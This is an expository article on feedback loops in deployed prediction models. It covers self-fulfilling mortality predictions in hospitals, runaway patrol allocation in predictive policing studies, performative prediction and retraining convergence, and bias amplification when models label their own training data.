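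The researchers also found that one model can make another less accurate. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already been using a model for kidney injury. When a hospital introduced both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* gives sepsis as an example. Some patients with sepsis die of it, so a model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also prevents deaths, which changes the records from which a later mortality model learns. A team that refits one model therefore needs to know about every other model the hospital uses.

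Retraining is not harmful in itself. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 had an average AUC of 0.875 over the following six years, and retraining it every six months raised this to 0.893. Most of the original model's deterioration came between 2020 and 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic, which suggests that the drift had an outside cause.

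### Predictions that come true because doctors believe them

In the examples so far, a high score leads to more treatment, but sometimes it leads to less. If a model predicts that a patient will die whatever happens, doctors may offer only palliative care, and a patient who could have recovered dies. The records then confirm the prediction, and retraining on them strengthens this self-fulfilling prophecy.

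Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with the records of 31,269 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019, about 10% of whom had died. They set each model's threshold so that it initially predicted death for 20% of the survivors (a 20% false positive rate). They then assumed that doctors followed the model, and changed the outcome of every wrongly flagged survivor to death before the next update. They left the deaths the model had missed unchanged, assuming that those patients would die even with treatment.

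This contaminates the data quickly. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 100 would die in any case and 900 would survive. The model flags 180 of the survivors, so the next training set contains 280 deaths. A model fitted to that set predicts death more readily, so it flags more survivors and adds more false deaths to the following set.

Adam and colleagues compared random forests updated every year with one trained on the first two years and never updated. The updated models did better when outcomes were clean but worse with the feedback loop. In another test, they updated a logistic regression about 50 times. Its false positive rate kept rising while its AUC barely moved. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, and the ranking stayed much the same while all the predicted risks gradually rose. Resetting the threshold after each update did not solve the problem, because the simulated hospital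 had to choose the threshold using records that already counted the false alarms as deaths.

Adjusting the model using only the latest batch damaged it most. Refitting it on the past year alone was nearly as bad, although earlier work on data from the same hospital had recommended this method for coping with outside drift. The model deteriorated more slowly when updates included the original, uncontaminated data, or when doctors followed the model only part of the time.

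Adam and colleagues also tried discarding every new case that the model had flagged. This came closest to an ideal correction that removed only the false deaths. But the model then receives no new outcomes for high-risk patients, which creates a selective labels problem.

The simulation is a worst case, as Adam and colleagues acknowledge, because it makes every false alarm fatal whenever doctors follow the model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific way this might happen. A machine that oxygenates blood outside the body can keep some patients with severe lung failure alive, and a hospital might reserve this scarce treatment for people with at least a 10% chance of survival. Suppose a model gives patients who have had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. They don't get the machine, they die, and the retrained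 model gives the next such patients a 0% chance. If the technology has improved, the hospital will not find out, because it no longer uses the machine on anyone in this group.

Balcarcel and colleagues add that both kinds of loop can affect intensive care. If a model warns of septic shock and doctors prevent it with fluids and drugs, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. They recommend measuring how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If clinicians nearly always act on the warnings, measured accuracy may fall because the warnings are helping to prevent harm.

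### Why measured accuracy misleads

Suppose that 100 untreated patients have a 50% risk of a bad outcome and another 100 have a 10% risk. A hospital then starts using a score to identify the high-risk group, and treatment cuts that group's risk to 10%. The number of bad outcomes falls from 60 to 20. The score's AUC falls from 0.74 to 0.5, no better than guessing, because both groups now have the same rate of bad outcomes. The score also predicts three times as many bad outcomes as occur. A hospital that judged the score by these figures would withdraw it, even though treatment guided by the score prevents two-thirds of the bad outcomes.

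Real monitoring data can be just as ambiguous. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a readmission score at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from 2018 to 2022. In the final year, readmissions seemed to be falling relative to the number predicted. Davis and colleagues point out that care might have improved or the score might have become less accurate.

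The opposite error is to keep a harmful score because it still looks accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A medical centre that wants to treat fewer people decides to treat only those a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

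In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. When everyone receives radiotherapy, tumour growth rate predicts survival with an AUC of 0.60. The centre then adopts the model and withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours. Twenty more patients die within six months, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because the wider gap between the groups makes survival easier to predict.

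Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUC indicates harm. In their setting, the model divides patients into two groups, doctors treated either everyone or no one before using it, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes, so the change in AUC shows whether that group's outcome rate has moved closer to the other group's or further from it.

| Whom the model selects for treatment | Earlier practice | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
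|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

Whether AUC rises or falls therefore does not show if a model helped or harmed patients, unless we know how they were treated before. If a treatment helps everyone and a model directs it to high-risk patients, AUC falls whether those patients are gaining the treatment or low-risk patients are losing it. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming unusually strong treatment effects. Their results do not yet cover models with many features, or hospitals where doctors already treated some patients and not others.

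Calibration gives a better warning in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. But a beneficial model loses calibration too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where the treatment has no effect, so a model that stays perfectly calibrated has not helped decide whom to treat.

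After refitting, the centre's model predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, which is correct as long as these patients go untreated. The model therefore passes the next calibration check, which removes the warning, and its prediction now seems to justify withholding the radiotherapy.

Official guidance mostly overlooks this problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that US and European medical regulators plan to monitor such models mainly by their predictive performance. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, does not require developers to report how treatment prompted by a model might affect its later performance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a score helps patients by giving it to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then comparing how their patients fare.

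## Why can patrol data run away from true crime rates?

Police record more incidents in places where they spend more time. If a department sends patrols to the districts where it has recorded the most crime, and adds what they find to the same records, a district's recorded crime can rise even if its true crime rate does not. A tax agency would have the same problem if it chose its audits by counting past audit findings.

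*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between discovered and reported incidents. Officers observe discovered incidents themselves, so these can come only from places that officers visit. Residents report the others, for instance in emergency calls, so reported incidents can come from a district with no patrol.

### An urn with two colours

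Ensign and colleagues model the loop with a Pólya urn, a standard tool in probability theory for processes that reinforce themselves. A department has one officer and two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each incident on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day has three steps:

1. The department draws a ball at random and puts it back.
2. It sends the officer to the district of that colour.
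3. If the officer finds an incident, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose a patrol finds an incident 6% of the time in district A and 5% of the time in district B. District A then has 6/11 of the crime, or 54.5%. Ensign and colleagues want each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

If p is the share of red balls, the department adds a red ball with probability 0.06p and a black one with probability 0.05(1 − p). The share of red among new balls is therefore

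0.06p / (0.06p + 0.05(1 − p)) = 6p / (5 + p)

When p is 50%, this gives 54.5%, which is correct. But once the urn is 54.5% red, 59% of the new balls are red, and when it is 90% red, 91.5% are. For any p between 0% and 100%, the share of red is higher on average among the new balls than in the urn, so the urn's share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that it tends to 100% whenever A's rate is higher, however small the difference.

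This can take a very long time. Relative to its size, the number of red balls grows 1.2 times as fast as the number of black balls, so whenever the number of black balls doubles, the number of red balls grows by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3. An urn that starts with 50 balls of each colour develops, on average, as follows.

| Patrols so far | Red balls (A) | Black balls (B) | A's share of patrols |
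|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 2,100 | 115 | 100 | 53% |
| 21,400 | 792 | 500 | 61% |
| 307,000 | 12,559 | 5,000 | 72% |
| 4.3 million | 199,000 | 50,000 | 80% |

The share changes more slowly as the urn fills, because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total. A department that drops old records keeps the urn small, so its patrols concentrate much faster.

If both districts have the same rate, a new ball is red with probability p, and the share of red balls has no tendency to rise or fall. Early finds still move it by chance, but each find has less effect as the urn fills, so the share settles. Its final value is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 80 red and 20 black balls from past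 patrols, district A keeps getting 80% of the patrols on average, even though the districts have equal crime.

The error comes from counting incidents without counting patrols. A lender that approves fewer people in one band gets fewer records from it, but the repayment rate in those records is still correct. The urn, by contrast, uses the number of records as its prediction. Dividing incidents by patrols would give rates of about 6% and 5% in the long run, as long as police kept visiting both districts.

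### Counting a finding for less

Ensign and colleagues' correction adds one step. After the officer finds an incident, the department draws a second ball and records the incident only if the two colours differ. A finding in A therefore enters the urn with probability 1 − p, and a finding in B with probability p. The chances of adding a ball on a given day become

- red: p · 0.06 · (1 − p)
- black: (1 − p) · 0.05 · p

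Both expressions contain the factor p(1 − p), which cancels in their ratio. New balls now arrive in the ratio of 6 red to 5 black, whatever the urn holds, and they gradually dilute the starting mixture. An urn that begins with 90 red and 10 black balls is on average about 58% red after 1,000 additions, and its red share approaches 54.5% as more balls are added.

Discarding findings wastes data, since a department that sends 90% of its patrols to A throws away 90% of what it finds there. It could instead keep every finding and weight it in inverse proportion to the district's share of patrols. Ensign and colleagues point out that survey statisticians handle samples drawn with unequal probabilities this way.

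Either version needs some patrols in both districts. In the urn model, random draws provide them. A department that always sent its officer to the district with the most balls would never visit the other one. Like the lender with band B, it would then have no findings from that district, so reweighting could not help.

### Adding residents' reports

Reports weaken the loop because they arrive wherever the officer is. Suppose they come in on 6% of days from A and 5% of days from B, and the department gives them the same weight as patrol findings. District A's share then settles at the value of p for which

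p = (0.06p + 0.06) / (0.06p + 0.05(1 − p) + 0.11)

The solution is 56.8%, only slightly above the correct 54.5%. If reports carry 10% of the weight, the share settles at 71%, and if they carry 1%, it settles at 95%. The distortion also grows with the difference between the districts. With rates of 10% and 5% and equal weights, A gets 73% of the patrols instead of the correct 67%. Ensign and colleagues note that prediction would be most useful when the differences are large. To remove the remaining error, they filter the patrol findings and leave the reports unfiltered.

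All of this assumes that residents report crime at its true rate. If people in A reported only half as large a share of incidents as people in B, a department relying on reports alone would give A 37.5% of its patrols. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites US survey research in which victims had reported only 40% of non-lethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes. Police conduct can also affect reporting, so a feedback loop can run through residents' reports as well. Isaac cites an estimate that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after officers there beat a man named Frank Jude.

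### The Oakland simulation

The best-known demonstration of such a loop uses the algorithm of PredPol, a US company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. The algorithm borrows from models of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into small boxes and predicts the rate of crime in box n at time t as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the box's background rate, and the sum is over past incidents in the box, which occurred at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the predicted rate by an amount that fades at a speed set by ω, and θ sets how strong the effect is. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of recorded crimes, and no data on race.

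In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied a predictive policing algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where people used drugs by combining a synthetic population of the city with a 2011 national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city in 2010. Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar in all these groups.

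That result shows an algorithm reproducing a bias already in its data, without any feedback. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which they added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the additions into later forecasts. The predicted crime rate in targeted places then rose further above the rate elsewhere than it did in a run without the additions. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation doesn't show that patrols actually find that much more crime.

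Critics of the study objected that the company behind PredPol said the software did not forecast drug crime. Isaac replied that the researchers chose drug crime because a health survey measured it independently of the police, and that a company lobbyist had listed it among the crimes PredPol could predict.

Ensign and colleagues used the same data to test their correction. They paired the Oakland region with the most recorded incidents (609) first with the second-highest region (379), then with a randomly chosen one (7). Based on estimated drug use, the top region should have received 56.7% of patrols in the first pairing and 61.0% in the second. They ran the urn 1,000 times for 1,000 days, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. When the urn took in only discovered incidents, the top region's share went to 100% in both pairings. With the correction, the share approached the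 right values.

They then filtered the data going into PredPol's algorithm in the same way, without changing the algorithm. Its forecasts, which had varied wildly between runs, now stayed around the correct ratio, though they were still noisy. In this test the department chose a district at random, with probability proportional to its predicted crime, whereas PredPol's customers received a list of the highest-ranked boxes.

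### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the map came from PredPol's algorithm or from a crime analyst, and the officers did not know which. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

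The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but reported crime there increased by a similar proportion or more, because the algorithm had chosen places with more of it.

| Division | Arrests in boxes: analyst / algorithm | Reported crimes in boxes: analyst / algorithm | Arrests per 100 crimes: analyst / algorithm |
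|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 / 61 | 221 / 714 | 14.9 / 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 / 57 | 485 / 1,021 | 7.0 / 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 / 208 | 993 / 1,937 | 10.3 / 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues disclose that two of them, Brantingham and Mohler, co-founded PredPol and were among its directors, so they had a stake in the outcome. Isaac, who had co-written the Oakland study, reanalysed the trial and disputed its conclusion. Most of the arrests were for offences that the algorithm did not predict, and a test that finds no significant difference does not prove that none exists. After dividing arrests by each group's population, Isaac found a significant rise in Black arrests inside the boxes. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because dividing by population doesn't change the ratio of arrests between the two kinds of day, and in Foothill that ratio compares two Black arrests with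 nine.

Neither analysis of the boxes tests for a runaway loop. The algorithm learned from crimes such as burglary, which victims mostly report, so extra arrests for other offences did not feed back into it. Each division also switched between the two methods at random from day to day. If the algorithm's patrols had distorted the crime records, they could have distorted the analyst's next map too, and a comparison of the two kinds of day would have missed it. A trial designed to find a loop would keep whole districts on one method for months or years, and compare where patrols went with a measure of crime that did not depend on patrols.

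Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kind of system they tested. They say pessimism may be warranted if a department feeds its model data on arrests, or on offences that officers have discretion over. The Oakland simulation used data of this kind, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest.

### Evidence from working systems

To measure a feedback loop, researchers need to know where officers went, and departments often cannot tell them. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reported that nobody could determine whether officers had spent their free time in PredPol's boxes, or whether doing so had led to any particular arrest.

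*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) came closest to measuring a feedback loop. In November 2019, a US jurisdiction of more than a million people added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol used to draw its daytime boxes. The software kept calculating the old boxes but stopped showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers saw with similar ones they did not.

Showing officers a box reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or nearly 30%. But calls about gunfire rose by more than 0.5 per 1,000, about as much as their average level. Both kinds of record fed into later forecasts, so patrols lowered the forecast by deterring crime and raised it by increasing reports of gunfire. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes a department includes in its data. The urn model leaves out deterrence,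 so it can represent only the upward effect. Jabri measured how patrols changed the records over a few months, but not how those changes affected later patrols.

Work from 2025 and 2026 still relies on simulation. One of the test cases in *FairSense* (2025) is a policing loop with synthetic crimes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot policing, which maps where past crimes cluster. It uses real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols. Each officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there, and in half of the eight scenarios residents also report 40% of crimes.

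Patrols became more unequal between neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios with PredPol, in six with a hot-spot map of the past month's crime, and in three with a map based on at least a year of records. The change was slower when the method used a longer period of records, as expected from the urn model. PredPol still had the lowest average inequality between neighbourhoods in six of the eight scenarios, because its patrols were more evenly distributed at the start.

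With records of aggravated assault, PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but with records of all crimes they mostly shifted towards white ones, contrary to what the Oakland study would suggest. The racial gap sometimes narrowed for a while as patrols moved from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's. Semsar and colleagues treated the police records as a complete list of crimes and assumed that patrols deter nobody, so these results describe how the algorithms behave and cannot show how Baltimore's police behaved.

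Researchers can no longer study PredPol in use. The company renamed itself Geolitica, and *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) reported that the company was closing and that its customers were moving to another firm's patrol software.

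## When does repeated retraining settle, and on what?

When a clinical score is repeatedly retrained, it can settle or keep alternating forever, depending on how doctors respond to it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of such loops. The theory applies to any prediction that changes the distribution of what it predicts, and it separates the question of whether retraining settles from whether the resulting model is any good.

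### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, such as the weights in a credit score, and D(θ) for the distribution of data it induces when in use. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always induces the same distribution, which leaves out recessions and other outside drift. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it induces itself:

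PR(θ) = average loss of θ on D(θ)

An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model, whereas a stable one only has to be the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. A lender can check whether its model is stable by comparing it with other models on the records it already has. Checking whether the model is optimal would require the data that each alternative would produce, which the lender can't observe without deploying that alternative.

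Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. In lending terms, suppose a lender predicts each borrower's probability of paying every instalment on time, and charges less interest when that probability is high. Half the borrowers are safe and half are risky. The model predicts a probability of 0.5 + θ for safe borrowers and 0.5 − θ for risky ones. Because the interest rate affects how easily people can pay, the true probabilities are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ.

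Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and tends to 0.25. The lender then predicts 75% and 25%, and both figures are correct. But θ = 1/3 has a lower performative risk. The lender then predicts 83.3% and 16.7%, while 76.7% and 23.3% of borrowers pay on time. These predictions are nearly 7 points out, but the average squared error is 0.183 instead of 0.188 because exaggerated predictions make borrowers' behaviour easier to predict. They also make risky borrowers pay on time less often. Performative risk includes only the lender's prediction errors, so a model that minimises it may still be bad for the people it describes.

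### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues' condition for convergence depends on three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the data react to the model. If two models' parameters differ by a distance d, their induced distributions differ by at most εd. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one into the other.
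- The smoothness β limits how hard a change in the data can pull on the fit. Moving a data point by a distance d changes the slope of the loss, as a function of the parameters, by at most βd.
- The curvature γ measures how firmly the data hold the best fit in place. At a distance d from the minimum, the slope of the loss is at least γd.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model.

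To see why, imagine two lenders whose models differ by a distance d. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd at any point. When both lenders refit, each model moves to the point where the slope of its own average loss is zero. At the first lender's new model, the second lender's slope is at most βεd, so the second lender's new model is at most εβd/γ away. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If the second lender's model is already at the stable point, it doesn't move, and the first lender's model approaches it as long as this ratio is below 1. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

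If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. One example is a loss of yθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and every outcome y equals εθ. This loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature. When θ is positive, y is positive, and the best fit is the lowest value allowed, −1. That makes y negative, so the next best fit is 1. The model keeps jumping between the two extremes forever, however small ε is.

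### Settling on the worst model

When feedback is weak, a stable model is usually a good one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for a loss with curvature of at least γ > 0, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where ε is the strength of the feedback and L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a data point moves. But L may be so large that this bound is uninformative.

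*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the worst available model. In a version with convenient numbers, the model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, every data point is z = 0.8θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. Both β and γ are 1, so the ratio is 0.8 and the theorem guarantees convergence. For a fixed z, the best fit is θ = z, so each retraining gives 80% of the previous θ. Starting from 1, θ becomes 0.8, 0.64, then 0.512, and converges to 0, the worst model.

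Substituting 0.8θ for z gives a performative risk of −0.3θ², which is −0.3 at either end of the range and 0 in the middle. Each round of retraining moves θ towards 0 and so makes the deployed model worse. The loss rewards agreement between θ and z, and a larger θ would produce a larger z, but each refit treats the current z as fixed. In this family of examples, retraining makes the model worse whenever εβ/γ lies between 0.5 and 1. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber who hears only agreement.

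### Thresholds and strong feedback

Some loops plausibly meet the sensitivity condition. In a standard model of applicants who game a credit score, each applicant shifts their features in proportion to the score's weights, so a small change in the weights causes a small shift in the data. But with a hard threshold of 70%, a small change can have a large effect, because an applicant whose predicted chance of repayment rises from 69.9% to 70.1% goes from no loan to a full one.

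A stable model may not exist when outcomes jump at a decision cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an example from Wisconsin's public schools, where students' chances of graduating jump at the cut-off for extra help. Users can also react abruptly. In a statistics blog post, *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, Jessica points out that staff may stop trusting a model after an update that conflicts with their expectations, and go back to making every decision themselves.

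Even without jumps, strong feedback may make a stable model impractical to find, although one exists under mild conditions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proved that once εβ/γ is more than slightly above 1, finding a stable model is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known fast algorithm.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by randomising over models. They use a "no-regret" algorithm to produce a sequence of models whose average loss eventually comes close to, or falls below, that of the best single model chosen in hindsight for the same data. Refitting to all past data is such an algorithm if the loss has enough curvature. For each new case, the decision-maker draws one of these models at random. They proved that the mixture is stable however people respond, meaning that no single model would have had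 a noticeably lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

A stable mixture of models can still lead to bad decisions. The clinical scores that the hospital refitted to all its past data form a stable mixture, because 30% is the best single prediction for the pooled outcomes, but they left about half the patients untreated. Similarly, randomising over models would not help a lender if every model in the mixture rejected band B.

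The number of deployments also matters, since a lender may wait years to see the effect of each model. In the original method, this number grows as a power of the precision required. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give a method for which it grows roughly as the number of parameters times the logarithm of the precision. They call the earlier literature's restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". Where those restrictions hold, averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture gives a single stable model.

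### Stable signals

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reached a more encouraging result about strong feedback by assuming that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. One example is a video platform. People watch good videos for longer, but they also spend more time on videos that the platform displays prominently, and it chooses those by predicted watch time. If fₜ(x) is the current prediction for video x, the average watch time is

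αf*(x) + b·fₜ(x)

The stable signal f* might be the video's quality. Its strength is α, which is above zero, and b is the strength of the feedback. (Hardt writes β for b.)

With squared loss, the best new prediction is the average outcome. Hardt adds a penalty, δ times the squared prediction, which is a form of regularisation. For a video with an average watch time of w, the refit then chooses the prediction p that minimises (p − w)² + δp². Setting the slope 2(p − w) + 2δp to zero gives p = w/(1 + δ), so the update rule is

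fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + b·fₜ) / (1 + δ)

Each round of retraining multiplies the predictions' distance from the fixed point by b/(1 + δ). The predictions therefore converge to αf*/(1 + δ − b) if |b| < 1 + δ. Developers normally use regularisation to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it damps the feedback.

Take α = 1 and f* = 1, and start from a prediction of 0.

| Round | b = 0.5, no penalty | b = 1.5, no penalty | b = 1.5, δ = 1 |
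|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 8.125 | 1.37 |
| In the long run | 2 | Grows without limit | 2 |

With feedback of 0.5, each round halves the remaining distance to 2. With feedback of 1.5, the predictions run away unless the platform adds the penalty, which reduces the multiplier from 1.5 to 0.75. (That both limits are 2 is a coincidence.)

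A video of half the quality, with f* = 0.5, would end at 1 in either convergent column, so retraining ranks the videos correctly. Hardt acknowledges that retraining preserves the ranking but not the absolute numbers. In the last column, the platform predicts 2, but viewers watch for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4. This error is acceptable for a platform that only needs to rank its videos, but not for a lender that approves loans at a 70% cutoff.

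Convergence can also be slow. Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on a platform's display ranking and 10% on an item's quality, and notes that retraining will eventually settle on quality. With b = 0.9 and no penalty, retraining takes 22 rounds to remove 90% of the initial error. That may be quick for a platform that retrains daily, but a lender that refits once a year would need 22 years.

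Hardt shows that two updates are enough to work out the answer without waiting for retraining to settle. In the last column, the first two changes are 0.5 and 0.375. Their ratio, 0.75, equals b/(1 + δ). Since 1 + δ is 2, b is 1.5. The update rule then gives a stable signal of 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 × 0 = 1. The calculation requires the signal and the feedback to stay the same between rounds.

The platform could also use b to calculate the stable point of the loss without a penalty, αf*/(1 − b), but should be wary of deploying it. When b is 1.5, the stable point is −2 for the better video and −1 for the worse one. Both predictions would match the outcomes they induce, but the model would rank the worse video above the better one.

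### Missing cases and uneven feedback

Hardt's result holds however the mix of cases changes between rounds, as long as no kind of case disappears. If a kind of case has no records, every prediction for it fits the data equally well, and the update rule no longer applies.

A hard approval threshold creates this gap. In the two-band example, refitting cannot correct the estimate for band B because that band has no repayment records. Under the update rule, a single refit without a penalty should correct it, since predictions don't affect repayment itself and b is therefore 0. The same gap caused the failure in Valdrighi and colleagues' counterexample.

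Uneven feedback can distort the ranking even when every case is observable. If b varies between cases, the prediction for each case settles at its stable signal divided by 1 + δ − b. Suppose one video has a signal of 1 and feedback of 0.2, and another has a signal of 0.8 and feedback of 0.6, perhaps because its thumbnail benefits more from a prominent position. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 1.25 and 2, so the video with the weaker signal ranks first. A penalty δ above 1.2 restores the right order, but the platform would need to know how the feedback differs to choose that value.

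The patrol urn with residents' reports shows the same effect. The reports were a stable signal, but district A's share of patrols still settled slightly too high because a patrol in A found more incidents than a patrol in B. If patrols in both districts had added findings at the same rate, the reports alone would have brought the share to its correct value.

### Models that label their own training data

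Feedback also arises when a model's outputs become training examples for its successor. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied which learning methods amplify a bias in this way. They imagine photographs of female healthcare workers, two-thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, in which nothing shows who does which job. The most accurate classifier labels every new photograph "nurse". If enough of these are added to double the size of the data set, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that labels a random two-thirds of the new photographs "nurse" is less accurate, but the share stays at 67%.

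Taori and Hashimoto call a learning method uniformly faithful if its outputs have nearly the same bias as its training data. Suppose people label m new examples in each round and the model labels k. If the method's error in reproducing the bias does not grow with the data set, then over all rounds the bias grows by at most (m + k)/m times the initial error. When the model labels 80% of new examples, this limit is five times the initial error.

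They tested this with image classifiers and a small language model, all much less capable than current systems. On a set of images, half of which showed dogs, the classifier behaved much like a random sampler. Although the model supplied 80% of new labels, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over about 90 rounds, and overall accuracy improved because the data set grew.

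A second classifier described what people in photographs were doing and who they were. For activities in which 70% of the people in the data were women, the first version predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds of retraining, the rate reached 97%, or 95% when people labelled half the new examples. For mostly male activities, the classifier came to predict "male" more often.

The language model, GPT-2 small, completed sentences either by sampling words at random according to their probabilities or by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The average number per output rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. Deliberately overfitting the model reduced the final beam-search average to 0.8, because an overfitted model behaves more like a sampler. Overfitting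 also made the text less coherent and more than doubled the rate at which the model repeated its training data.

Hardt's 2026 analysis fits these results. It assumes that language models reproduce the distribution of their training data exactly, so they have no faithfulness error. If each new training set combines fresh human text with text from the latest model, each round multiplies any initial error by the model's share of the data. When that share is 80%, the error falls to 80% of its previous size. If developers instead keep all earlier text, as in Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, the error still disappears, but much more slowly. When a fifth of each addition is human text, each halving of the error multiplies the total number of rounds needed by about 32. Beam search and other methods that always choose the most likely answer do not meet Hardt's assumption, so they can amplify a bias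 even with a steady supply of human data.

### Changing people and learning from them

Most of these results assume that the model's owner has unlimited data. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model fitted to a limited sample will work for the whole population when people react to its predictions. They proved upper limits on the error, and these limits rise with the share of the sample that reacts. More data will not bring them down to zero unless that share also shrinks towards zero. Repeated retraining raises the limits further, and they grow exponentially with the number of rounds if the reactions are strong enough.

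One example is an employment agency that offers job training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The more people the training helps, the less the agency can learn from its records about how long they would have stayed unemployed without it. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicts and the rest of the population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate until the agency introduces it nationwide.

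Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the limits with German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3%), and the researchers treated all these changes as reactions to predictions. With 95% confidence, a refitted model's logarithmic loss on the population would exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.30, though the actual gap could be far smaller. Of the 0.30, only 0.01 came from the limited sample size, and the other 0.29 came from the 3% whose features had changed. For comparison, predicting 50% for everyone gives a loss of 0.69.

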